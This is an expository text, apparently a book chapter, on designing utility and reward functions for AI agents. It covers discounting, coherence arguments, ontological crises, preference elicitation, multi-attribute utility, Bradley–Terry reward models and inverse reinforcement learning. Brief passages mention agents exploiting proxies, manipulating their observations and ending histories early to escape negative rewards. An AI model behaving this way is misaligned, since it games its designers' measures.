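With a potential function, an agent gains nothing by going in circles. The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to collect it again could be scored on each change in the floor's cleanliness, so that dumping the dirt loses exactly as many points as cleaning it up gains. But the function ignores how the agent reaches the end state, including any noise or wasted power that the state doesn't record.

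### An alarm rule that needs a timer

Suppose the owner wants the agent to acknowledge every alarm within three steps. The agent may be busy, so any of the three steps is equally good. Each miss loses the agent 10 points. The raw state records only whether an unacknowledged alarm is sounding, and the agent can wait or acknowledge the alarm.

No reward function on this raw state works. Let w be the reward for waiting during an alarm and a the reward for acknowledging it, with quiet steps earning 0. Acknowledging at once earns a, and waiting one step first earns w + a. The owner considers these equally good, so w must be 0. But then waiting three steps, or thirty, before acknowledging also earns a, so the agent loses nothing by being late. Discounting doesn't help, because any w that makes waiting one step as good as acknowledging at once makes every longer wait equally good too.

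A small penalty for each step the agent waits doesn't match the owner's preference. At 1 point per step, an agent that answers ten alarms one step after they start loses as many points as one that ignores a single alarm for ten steps. The owner doesn't mind the ten short delays but strongly objects to the long one.

The rule breaks the fifth axiom because the past affects the ranking of futures. At the start of an alarm, "acknowledge now" and "wait once, then acknowledge" are equally good. After two waits, the second plan is late, so the first is better.

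Adding a timer to the state fixes the problem. The timer goes to 1 when an alarm starts, rises by 1 each time the agent waits, and returns to 0 when the agent acknowledges the alarm.

| Timer | Reward for acknowledging | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 (timer goes to 2) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 (timer goes to 3) |
| 3 | 0 | −10 (timer goes to "late") |
| Late | 0 | 0 (timer stays at "late") |

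Each reward now depends only on the current state and action, and the totals match the owner's rule. Under that rule, though, once an alarm is late, the agent loses nothing more by ignoring it forever, so the owner will probably want to add a further penalty in the last row of the table.

The agent must be able to read the timer too. If only the program that computes the rewards has access to it, the agent can't tell a third wait from a first. Adding timers also multiplies the number of states. Ten independent alarms, each with a five-value timer, give 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million.

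*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences that depend on a memory variable of this kind, which a fixed rule updates at every step. One axiom, dynamic consistency, applies to two plans that begin with the same choice. If one plan will be at least as good as the other at the next step, whatever happens in between, it must be at least as good now.

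Adding memory can repair a failure of the fifth axiom but not of the first four. For example, an owner may want the highest expected output that keeps the chance of an explosion at or below 0.5%. A fast setting yields 100 units with a 0.8% risk and a slow one yields 80 units with a 0.2% risk, so the owner chooses slow. Then the owner learns there is a 50% chance that a power cut will prevent the run. The risks fall to 0.4% and 0.1%, both within the limit, so the owner switches to fast. This violates independence, since the power cut affects both settings equally. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form, which maximize one total subject to a limit on another, can also violate continuity.

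### What discounting does

The factor γ(t) in the theorem is a *discount*. Designers often use the same γ at every step, so a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value. If γ is 0.9, an explosion ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its full loss, and one twenty steps away counts for 12%.

Discounting changes how much risk the agent accepts. Without it, the reactor's agent keeps to the owner's limit of a 1% risk. If shutting down would lose 1 point now and the explosion would come ten steps later, discounting reduces the loss from the explosion from 100 points to 34.9. The agent then keeps the reactor running until the risk exceeds 1/34.9, or 2.9%. With a delay of twenty steps it tolerates a risk of 8.2%, although the owner agreed to neither figure.

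The effect also depends on the length of a step. If an engineer goes from one check a minute to two and leaves γ at 0.9, the weight of an explosion ten minutes away falls from 35% to 12%. To keep it at 35%, the engineer has to raise γ to about 0.95, the square root of 0.9.

A designer can judge a discount by translating it into a probability. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a discount of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance at every step that the process ends and nothing afterwards counts. That might suit a robot that often breaks down, but it makes little sense for a reactor that reliably runs for forty steps. The Markov Reward Theorem lets the discount vary, so the designer can set it to 1 during the batch and 0 at the end. Bowling and colleagues also cite work by Silviu Pitis (2019) showing that a single fixed discount can't capture every preference that seems rational.

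One advantage of a constant discount is that it keeps the total finite when a history has no end, provided the rewards are bounded. Another is that it keeps plans stable. Bowling and colleagues describe a person who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. An agent with preferences like these might schedule maintenance for next month and then postpone it every time. With a constant γ, the preference between two payments a day apart doesn't depend on how far off they are.

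### Why "it has a utility function" predicts so little

Any behavior maximizes some utility function over whole histories, as Rohin Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For any policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The original policy maximizes U because it earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less.

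Shah's examples of agents that maximize a utility function over histories include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A". A reactor controller with a cut wire, which continues whatever the sensor reads, also maximizes such a function, one that gives 1 for continuing and 0 for shutting down. Knowing only that a machine maximizes some utility function over histories therefore doesn't rule out any behavior.

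Shah was answering the argument that a very capable AI system will look like a maximizer of expected utility to human observers, because the system could spot any mistake that they could. On this argument, the system must therefore pursue goals, and will be dangerous if those goals are even slightly wrong. Shah objects that a system can maximize utility without pursuing goals, as the twitching robot does. He makes an exception for systems that contain an explicit utility function, because such a function has to be fairly simple and he expects simple functions to produce goal-directed behavior most of the time. ACAS X, with its written costs, fits this exception, but most agents built on language models don't.

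*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the original argument's logic but holds that the argument misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021) argues more fully, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that a consideration can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out, and that consistency depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on what it does.

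In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership without mornings, when the original cost $5. An observer could invent a utility function that favors this sequence. But if the program in fact compares money and memberships inconsistently, its makers have a reason to fix it, and so does the program if it can detect the waste. Grace thinks such repairs usually leave an agent closer to a consistent version of what it already wanted than to a twitching robot. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and notes that people still make Allais's choices.

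Her reply gives more reason to expect goal-directed behavior from systems that already have something like preferences. Training can provide similar evidence. A developer who rewards a system for later results, such as whether its code passes a test, penalizes it for going in circles, even if some utility function would make circling rational.

The claim that an agent maximizes expected utility is testable only once someone has named the outcomes. Suppose the claim is that a controller maximizes expected utility over normal batches, shutdowns and explosions, and prefers a normal batch to an explosion. A controller that continues at a 2% risk of explosion but shuts down at a 0.5% risk can't fit that description. If a normal batch is worth 100 and an explosion 0, continuing at 2% implies that a shutdown is worth at most 98, but shutting down at 0.5% implies that it is worth at least 99.5.

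### When the agent's model of the world changes

A designer who scores states relies on a particular list of states. If the agent later adopts a better model of the world, its utility function may refer to things the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. He imagines an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how to score a state.

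De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into a set of probabilities over the old ones. If φ(s | n) is the probability that new state n corresponds to old state s, the new utility is

U_new(n) = Σₛ φ(s | n) · U_old(s).

To find φ, a program also searches for a translation in the other direction and adjusts both until each model can approximate the other. If the program translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same result as it would by predicting the effect in the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

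De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. As desired, the agent still gave a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everything else. The example is easy because the sensor identifies the goal in both models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

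The translation can also underrate new kinds of harm, because the new utilities are averages of the old ones and so no new state can score below the worst old state. If the reactor's agent learns about a toxic release that the owner would consider far worse than an explosion, the translation can't give the release a utility below 0. When a new model introduces a new kind of harm, the agent should ask people what utility to give that harm.

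A designer could instead define utility on what the agent observes, because the possible observations stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejects this because observations are only a proxy for the world, and the agent may find ways to manipulate them.

### Histories that stop early

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes the observation-based approach. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected sum of rewards. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers use it to study ideal agents. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions over histories of actions and observations.

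They require the utility function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history must almost determine the whole history's utility. This is different from the continuity axiom. Without this requirement, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives slightly more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous.

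Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict a history only up to a certain point. A common interpretation is that the agent dies there, so the designer must assign utilities to histories that stop. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next, and they examine a rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

Whether an agent treats the end of a history as death or as ignorance of what follows can change which policy it prefers. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. If the end means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, a pessimistic agent assumes the worst continuation, which still gives 1 at every step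 because the example allows no lower reward. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it to the safe one. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance, and they leave open what should replace it.

Treating a stopped history as death creates its own problem when every reward is negative. The missing steps count as 0, so ending the history early raises the total. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2016 study of the resulting suicidal behavior. For example, a reactor agent that loses 1 point for energy use at each of forty steps would lose only 5 points instead of 40 by letting the vessel explode after the fifth step, unless the designer also penalizes the explosion.

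## Getting the numbers by asking people

The reactor has only three outcomes so far, so its utilities could be set by asking the owner one question, about what risk of an explosion is worth taking to save a batch. But if batches also vary in size, purity and energy use, there are thousands of outcomes, and nobody could answer a question about each. Decision analysts therefore describe outcomes by their *attributes*, the measurable ways in which they differ. They ask about each attribute separately and then about how the attributes compare. A designer can also fit utilities to choices people have already made, but an interview works even for a plant that nobody has run yet.

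The interview has six steps:

1. List everything the owner wants from the plant.
2. Ask why each item matters, and keep asking until only the fundamental objectives remain.
3. Choose a measurable attribute for each objective.
4. Draw a utility curve for each attribute, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best.
5. Set the weights that combine the curves into one number.
6. Check the answers against each other.

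### From objectives to attributes

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns the early steps into a procedure for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. In its driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, while "avoid tolls" is a way of saving money. The reactor's owner might begin with "keep the temperature below 150 °C" and, when asked why, explain that overheating weakens the steel and spoils the product. The fundamental objectives are a sound vessel and a pure product, and the temperature matters only because it affects them.

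People often leave out objectives when asked what they want to achieve. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommend prompting them for more, asking about extreme scenarios, and interviewing groups.

Few objectives can be measured directly, so the designer needs proxies. Shi and Knox suggest trip duration for time and peak acceleration for collisions. Peak acceleration can mislead, because a car that brakes hard to avoid a collision scores badly. Where an agent could exploit a proxy, they suggest using several, chosen so that the agent can do well on all of them only by behaving roughly as the designer intended.

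This usually produces too many attributes, some of which duplicate others. Shi and Knox reduce the list with a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. A variable counts as covered if the designer measures it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. Suppose overheating is the only cause of damage to the steel, while overheating and poor feedstock together determine purity. Inspecting the steel costs 50 units, testing purity 10, testing feedstock 3 and logging the temperature 1. Measuring the steel and the purity directly costs 60, but measuring temperature and feedstock covers both for 4. On a large graph, a standard minimum-cut algorithm finds the cheapest cover.

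The saving depends on the graph being complete. If corrosion also weakens the steel, the temperature log won't show that damage. Measuring causes instead of effects also creates a problem in interviews. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people give a proxy more weight than they give the objective behind it. They advise weighting the fundamental objectives and using a separate model to link the proxies to them. A designer can follow both pieces of advice by asking the owner about damaged steel and having an engineer work out how much damage an hour at 160 °C does.

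### Drawing a curve for each attribute

Suppose batches range from 2 to 10 tonnes. The output curve gives 2 tonnes a utility of 0 and 10 tonnes a utility of 1, and the interviewer needs some points in between. *Debiasing or regularisation* defines the two usual methods for finding them, using states of health as its example.

In a *standard gamble*, the designer fixes the outcome and asks the owner for a probability. For example, what chance of 10 tonnes, with 2 tonnes otherwise, is as good as 5 tonnes for certain? If the owner says 50%, the utility of 5 tonnes is 0.5, by the same reasoning used to get 99 for the shutdown.

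To find a *certainty equivalent*, the interviewer fixes the probability and asks for the outcome. For example, the interviewer asks the owner what certain output is as good as an even chance of 2 or 10 tonnes. If the owner says 5 tonnes, that output again gets a utility of 0.5. The interviewer can then ask about an even chance of 5 or 10 tonnes to find the output with a utility of 0.75, and about an even chance of 2 or 5 tonnes to find the one with a utility of 0.25.

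Each method can be used to check the other. An owner who says that an even chance of 2 or 10 tonnes is worth 5 should also say that 5 tonnes is worth a 50% chance of 10. If the second answer is 65%, the two answers give the curve different heights at 5 tonnes. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, ran this check on the same people in both orders, for gains and for losses, and found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments. Their simplest explanation is that a standard gamble leads people to treat the certain outcome as something they already own. They then see the gamble as a chance of losing it, so they demand better odds.

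Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility describes choices well when every option is risky, but fails near certainty for about 40% of people. The method in *Lottery Equivalents* avoids this problem by comparing lotteries only with other lotteries. The interviewer might offer a 50% chance of 5 tonnes and ask what chance of 10 tonnes is as good, where both lotteries otherwise give 2 tonnes. An answer of 25% gives 5 tonnes a utility of 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The paper also warns against using one answer in the next question, as the certainty-equivalent method does with the 5 tonnes, because an error in the first answer then spreads to the later ones and may grow.

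Health researchers use a third method, the time trade-off, which asks how many years of life a person would give up to be in full health. *QALYs without bias* confirms the usual finding that standard gambles give higher utilities than time trade-offs, and tries to remove the bias by estimating how strongly each person reacts to losses and distorts probabilities. The reactor's 99 came from a standard gamble in which one option was a guaranteed shutdown, so it may be too high for the same reasons.

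A catastrophic worst outcome causes another problem. With an explosion at 0 and a shutdown at 99, every lesser mishap has to fit between 99 and 100. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, which uses death as its zero, notes that rounding can make such crowded utilities look equal. It sets death at 0 and the next-worst state at 1 during estimation, then rescales. The reactor's interviewer can also ask about minor mishaps on a smaller scale. If losing half a batch is as good as an even chance of a normal batch or a shutdown, its utility is 99.5. This is another chained answer, so any error in the 99 carries over.

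### Setting the weights

*Swing weighting* starts from an imaginary batch with the worst level of every attribute. The interviewer asks which attribute the owner would most like to move from worst to best, and gives that swing 100 points. The owner then rates the other swings against it. If raising output from 2 to 10 tonnes gets 100 and cutting energy use from its highest level to its lowest gets 50, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

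The weights apply only to those ranges. If a new contract limits output to between 6 and 10 tonnes, and the output curve is straight, the output swing is worth half as much as before and the two weights should be equal. Many people don't make this adjustment because they are thinking about how important output is in general. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call this range insensitivity. They recommend stating the ranges explicitly, using swings or direct trade-offs, and comparing the results of several methods. An interviewer can expose the problem by changing a range and asking for the weights again.

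Weights also depend on how the designer organizes the list of objectives. People tend to spread weight evenly, and splitting an objective in two can change its total weight. If "safety" is split into "burns" and "toxic exposure", the interviewer should first ask for the weight of safety as a whole, then divide it between the two.

### When the attributes may simply be added

Adding the weighted curves assumes that the value of improving one attribute doesn't depend on the level of another. This is doubtful for output and purity, since ten tonnes of an impure product may be hard to sell. The lecture slides by Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, give the standard test, from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook. The owner compares two lotteries:

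- an even chance of a large, pure batch or a small, impure one;
- an even chance of a large, impure batch or a small, pure one.

The owner compares two lotteries, each giving a 50% chance of a large batch and a 50% chance of a pure one. In the first, the batch is either large and pure or small and impure. In the second, it is either large and impure or small and pure. If the owner is indifferent between the lotteries, and remains so for other levels of size and purity, the utilities of size and purity can be added.

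If the owner isn't indifferent, a weaker condition may still hold. Output and purity are *mutually utility independent* if the owner's preferences between lotteries over output are the same at every level of purity, and the other way round. The utility of a batch is then

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the heights of the output and purity curves. The weight k₁ is the utility of a batch with the best output and the worst purity, and k₂ is the utility of one with the worst output and the best purity. Both come from standard gambles. Swing weights that the interviewer has scaled to sum to 1 won't do, because the scaling removes the interaction.

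Suppose the owner finds a large, impure batch as good as a 30% chance of a large, pure one and a small, impure one otherwise, so k₁ is 0.3. The same question about a small, pure batch gives 0.5. The weights sum to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the product term. The interaction constant is k = 0.2/(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.2/0.15, or about 1.33, and the formula can also be written as a product, the Keeney–Raiffa multiplicative form:

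1 + ku = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂).

For a batch halfway up both curves, the right side is 1.2 × 1.333 = 1.6, so u = 0.6/1.333 = 0.45. The table compares this form with simple addition, which uses weights of 0.375 and 0.625 (0.3 and 0.5 scaled to sum to 1).

| Batch | Output curve | Purity curve | Multiplicative form | Simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, impure | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
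| Small, pure | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Small, fairly pure | 0 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| Halfway on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

An agent that only adds would choose the small, fairly pure batch over the halfway one, but the owner would choose the halfway one. A positive k means the attributes are complements, each worth more when the other is high. A negative k means they are substitutes, like two backup pumps that could each cool the reactor alone. When k is 0, the formula reduces to addition.

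For more attributes, *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions under which a utility function must be either multiplicative or additive. There are as many conditions as attributes, and an owner can realistically judge each one because it involves only a trade-off between two attributes or lotteries over one. The paper applies the method to a decision about Mexico City's airport with six attributes. Without such conditions, six attributes with five levels each would have 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations to ask about. For cases where only some attributes interact, Bacchus and Grove (2013) use a graph to show which groups of attributes have utilities that can be added.

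### Narrowing the weights with comparisons

Shi and Knox infer weights from choices between two imaginary results instead of asking for them directly. Suppose output has weight w and energy saving has weight 1 − w. An owner who prefers the full swing in output to the full swing in energy has a w above 0.5. The owner then chooses between a third of the output swing and the full energy swing, which are equally good when w is 0.75. If the owner now picks energy, w lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

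With more attributes, each answer divides the region of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the method picks questions whose boundary passes through the region's center. According to Shi and Knox, the number of questions is proportional to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of attributes, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. Doubling the number of attributes therefore slightly more than doubles the number of questions, and making the tolerated error ten times smaller adds a fixed number of questions per attribute.

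Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, find that one of the cutting methods Shi and Knox recommend works well in practice but can stall, with no guarantee of how many questions it will need to pin down the weights. The region of possible weights can lose most of its volume and still be long and thin, leaving some weights uncertain. They also prove that if utilities can take any form in which more is better, the number of questions needed to find the best option can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Assuming that weighted attributes add up makes a short interview possible. A designer who expects two attributes to interact can keep that assumption by including the product of their curves as an extra attribute.

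The owner's answers can never conflict, because every question divides the region of weights that are still possible and either answer leaves part of it. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also lets a careless answer go unnoticed and permanently rule out the right weights. The designer therefore needs some redundant questions to detect mistakes. The interview must also include some gambles, because the designer can't learn the owner's attitude to risk from comparisons between guaranteed results.

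### The heart-transplant study

Zilberstein and colleagues tried this kind of interview with real people. In earlier studies of organ allocation, researchers often asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked about the results of the whole US system for allocating hearts, and left it to a computer to find the rules that would produce them. Participants compared pairs of imaginary results on six measures. In one pair, option B gave 10.4 extra years of life per donated heart, against 9.7 for option A, and led to fewer deaths on the waiting list. But B gave transplants to only 57.2% of patients from poor communities, against 62.6% for A. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

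The algorithm first asked up to 30 region-cutting questions. If the weights were still too uncertain, it switched to a slower method with a guaranteed limit on the expected number of questions. The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Each then answered ten random questions to test how well the fitted utilities predicted new answers.

| Margin allowed | All check questions | Without "too close to call" |
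|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

With a margin of 0.1, a prediction counts as correct unless the rejected option's fitted utility exceeds the chosen option's by more than 0.1. This raises the score, because either choice counts as correct when the two utilities are within 0.1 of each other. The 75.8% is therefore the better measure of how often the fitted utilities predict the person's choice.

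Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, which could in principle pick up preferences that a weighted sum misses. The weighted sum matched 82.3% of these participants' check answers, and the best language-model method, which also received the fitted weights, matched 79.2%. The difference is four answers out of 130, which is too small to show which approach is better.

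On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, 0.12 to the overall transplant rate, 0.10 to the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, 0.09 to the rate for socioeconomically disadvantaged patients, and 0.04 to the distance a heart travels. These weights depend on the ranges used, which were 5 to 22 years for life gained and 0 to 1,000 miles for distance. At the average weights, one extra year of life per heart is worth about 540 miles of travel.

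The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximize the average utility function and tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the utility that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A simple policy of giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92%, so most of the improvement required knowing only that years of life matter most. The researchers also measured the results with the elicited function, so the 95% figure shows that the policy fits the answers of the 26 people they asked. Those people came from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates.

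### Money and risks to life

Money is a convenient common unit because people already use it to compare unlike things. In *pricing out*, the interviewer asks how much the owner would pay to improve each attribute. The answers can also be used to check the weights. Suppose a lost batch costs $50,000, and the owner, who cares only about average cost, would accept at most a 1% chance of an explosion to save it. An explosion is then 100 times as bad as losing the batch, equivalent to a loss of $5 million.

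To price the explosion directly, the owner also has to put a figure on the risk to the operators. Economists do this by asking people what they would pay to remove a small risk. If each of 10,000 workers would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. This is the *value of a statistical life*. If an explosion would do $3 million of damage and has a 50% chance of killing one operator, it costs $3 million + 0.5 × $10 million = $8 million. The acceptable risk is then 50,000/8,000,000, or about 0.6%, and the utility of a shutdown rises from 99 to about 99.4. The owner's answers conflict, so the interviewer has to ask which one the owner stands by.

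The price of a risk comes from small risks spread over many people, so it doesn't measure what anyone would accept for certain death. Richer people can pay more to avoid the same risk, so using each group's own figure would give less protection to a poor neighborhood than to a rich one. An average in dollars can also understate a large loss, since losing $8 million at once might bankrupt a company that could absorb 160 lost batches spread over ten years. To account for this, one approach in Panchal's slides first ranks outcomes that are certain on one scale, such as money, and then uses gambles to draw a single utility curve over that scale.

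### Whose answers count

The owner gains from each batch, but the operators and the neighbors bear much of the risk. *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* (Keeney, 1974) is about how to combine several people's utility functions into one. Someone has to decide how much it matters to move one person from their worst outcome to their best, compared with doing the same for another. Individual interviews can't supply these comparisons, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary 0 and 1. Either an outside decision-maker, whom Keeney calls a benevolent dictator, or the group as a whole can make them.

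The simplest group utility function is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, which John Harsanyi derived in 1955. Keeney points out that this sum doesn't account for the balance between people. With equal weights, a coin toss that decides whether everyone at the plant does well or everyone does badly scores the same as one that decides which half does well and which half does badly. If the group cares about the difference, its utility function needs an interaction term, as the function for output and purity did.

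Zilberstein and colleagues scaled each participant's set of weights to the same length, then took the simple average. The scaling is itself a comparison between people, and they note that the answers could be combined in other ways. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, offer a way to reduce bargaining. Under some conditions, pairs of people need to agree about only a single attribute, such as its weight or what they would pay for it, and the rest of the group function follows.

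### When to stop asking

In the heart study, 22 people gave up before the end, after an average of 8.3 questions. Each additional question takes more of the participants' time and also biases the sample toward people with the patience to finish.

A question is worth asking only if some answer to it would change what the agent does. The reactor's agent, with its one sensor, shuts down on a high reading and continues on a normal one for any shutdown utility between about 95.5 and 99.99, so asking the owner to choose between 99 and 99.4 would make no difference. In less clear cases, the designer can calculate the most utility the agent could lose under any weights consistent with the answers so far, and stop asking when that loss is small. Zilberstein and colleagues warn that this assurance applies only to the options the designer considered. If the agent later gets new options, the designer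 may have to ask more questions.

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies an assistant that can either ask about a preference or guess it from what most people like. Park and colleagues tested their model on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, with each question reducing utility by 0.3 times what a correct guess added. Average utility was highest with four questions out of ten. But stopping there favors people with common tastes, because the assistant guesses the remaining preferences from the majority. As the researchers gave more weight to the people the assistant served worst, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. A plant designer faces the same choice between interviewing the few residents who live closest to the reactor and assuming that they want what the rest of the town wants.

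Language models can now run the interview. In *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), a language model handles the conversation while a separate program keeps 200 weighted guesses about the person's utility function. The system can ask for comparisons, firm rules or free-text answers. At each turn it picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the ranking of options, with some adjustments, and it stops when the ranking has settled. It starts from survey data about similar people, so it needs fewer questions but may misjudge someone unusual.

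Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on five types of investor, all played by another language model, with 75 portfolios to choose from. After five turns, its recommendations fell short of the best portfolio by 0.038 on average, a shortfall over 90% smaller than that of two earlier systems. For some investor types the recommendations later got worse, and a version that asked only for comparisons did better by the end. The simulated investors had weighted-sum utilities, the form the system assumes. Real people may have preferences of another form and give inconsistent answers, so the system still needs to be tested with them.

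## Learning the numbers from people's choices and behaviour

Interviews take up people's time, and a plant may already have years of logs showing what its operators did. A designer can fit a utility function to those logs, or to thousands of quick comparisons between pairs of outcomes. Either way, the designer must assume how people's utilities lead to their choices, and a wrong assumption makes the fitted utilities inaccurate.

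### From choice rates to utility differences

People given the same two options don't always make the same choice. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses this inconsistency as a measurement. It makes the probability of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(B) − u(A))).

Equal utilities give a probability of 50%. The designer converts a choice rate into a utility difference by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. If people choose A 73% of the time, the difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A difference of 2 corresponds to a rate of 88%, and a difference of 3 to 95%.

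In a Bradley–Terry model, only the gap between two scores affects the predicted choice rates, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Rescaling an ordinary utility function doesn't affect choices, but multiplying every Bradley–Terry score by 10 changes the predicted rates, because the unit of the scale comes from how consistently people choose.

This makes the scores risky to use as utilities. Suppose 99.9% of choices favor a normal batch over a lost one, and 99.9% favor a lost batch over an explosion. Both gaps in score are then ln(999), or about 6.9, although the owner's answers about gambles made the second gap 99 times as large as the first. The scores are equally spaced because people reliably pick the better of two outcomes even when it is only slightly better. An agent that used these scores would keep the reactor running until the risk of an explosion reached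 50%. The designer can guard against this by having people compare gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes.

The Bradley–Terry model also restricts how choice rates relate to each other. If 73% choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, then 88% should choose A over C, because the odds multiply. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that choice rates fit the model if and only if each option can be given a positive number such that the odds between any two options equal the ratio of their numbers. When the data break this rule, fitting produces the closest Bradley–Terry model, with more weight on pairs that people compared more often. For example, if 73% choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and people compare each pair equally often, all three options get the same score. The fitted model then predicts a 50% choice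 rate for every pair, and a designer can't detect the cycle from the scores alone.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use Bradley–Terry to turn people's judgments into a training signal. People, or another language model, compare two answers to the same prompt. The developer then takes a pretrained language model, removes the part that predicts the next word, and adds a layer that outputs a single number, the score r. Training adjusts this *reward model* to make the following loss small:

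loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Once the reward model is ready, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train another language model to write answers that score highly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on score differences and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends checking a reward model on comparisons left out of training and on the resulting behavior. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, similarly describes Bradley–Terry scores as unbounded and noisy, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. The recipe combines the score with a penalty for length.

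Some of the noise comes from the judgments themselves. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Nathan Lambert argues that the preferences people give in this work satisfy essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They drift during labeling, depend on framing, and can form cycles when the answers are complex. According to *CDRRM* (2026), the field has moved toward reward models that write a critique before judging, and some of these models follow a list of criteria. A developer can read the critique to see why an answer scored badly, which they couldn't learn from the score alone.

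### Working backward from behavior

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from a record of what someone did in each situation. A typical program picks an initial reward function, computes how a person with that reward function would behave, compares the result with the record, and adjusts the function.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics. Researchers in both fields usually assume that the probability of an action *a* in state *s* is proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/σ), where Q is the reward for the action plus the expected rewards that follow, and σ measures how noisy the choices are. With two actions and σ equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with Q in place of u. The program can therefore infer differences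 in Q from the record, but it still has to separate the immediate reward from what the person expected to happen later.

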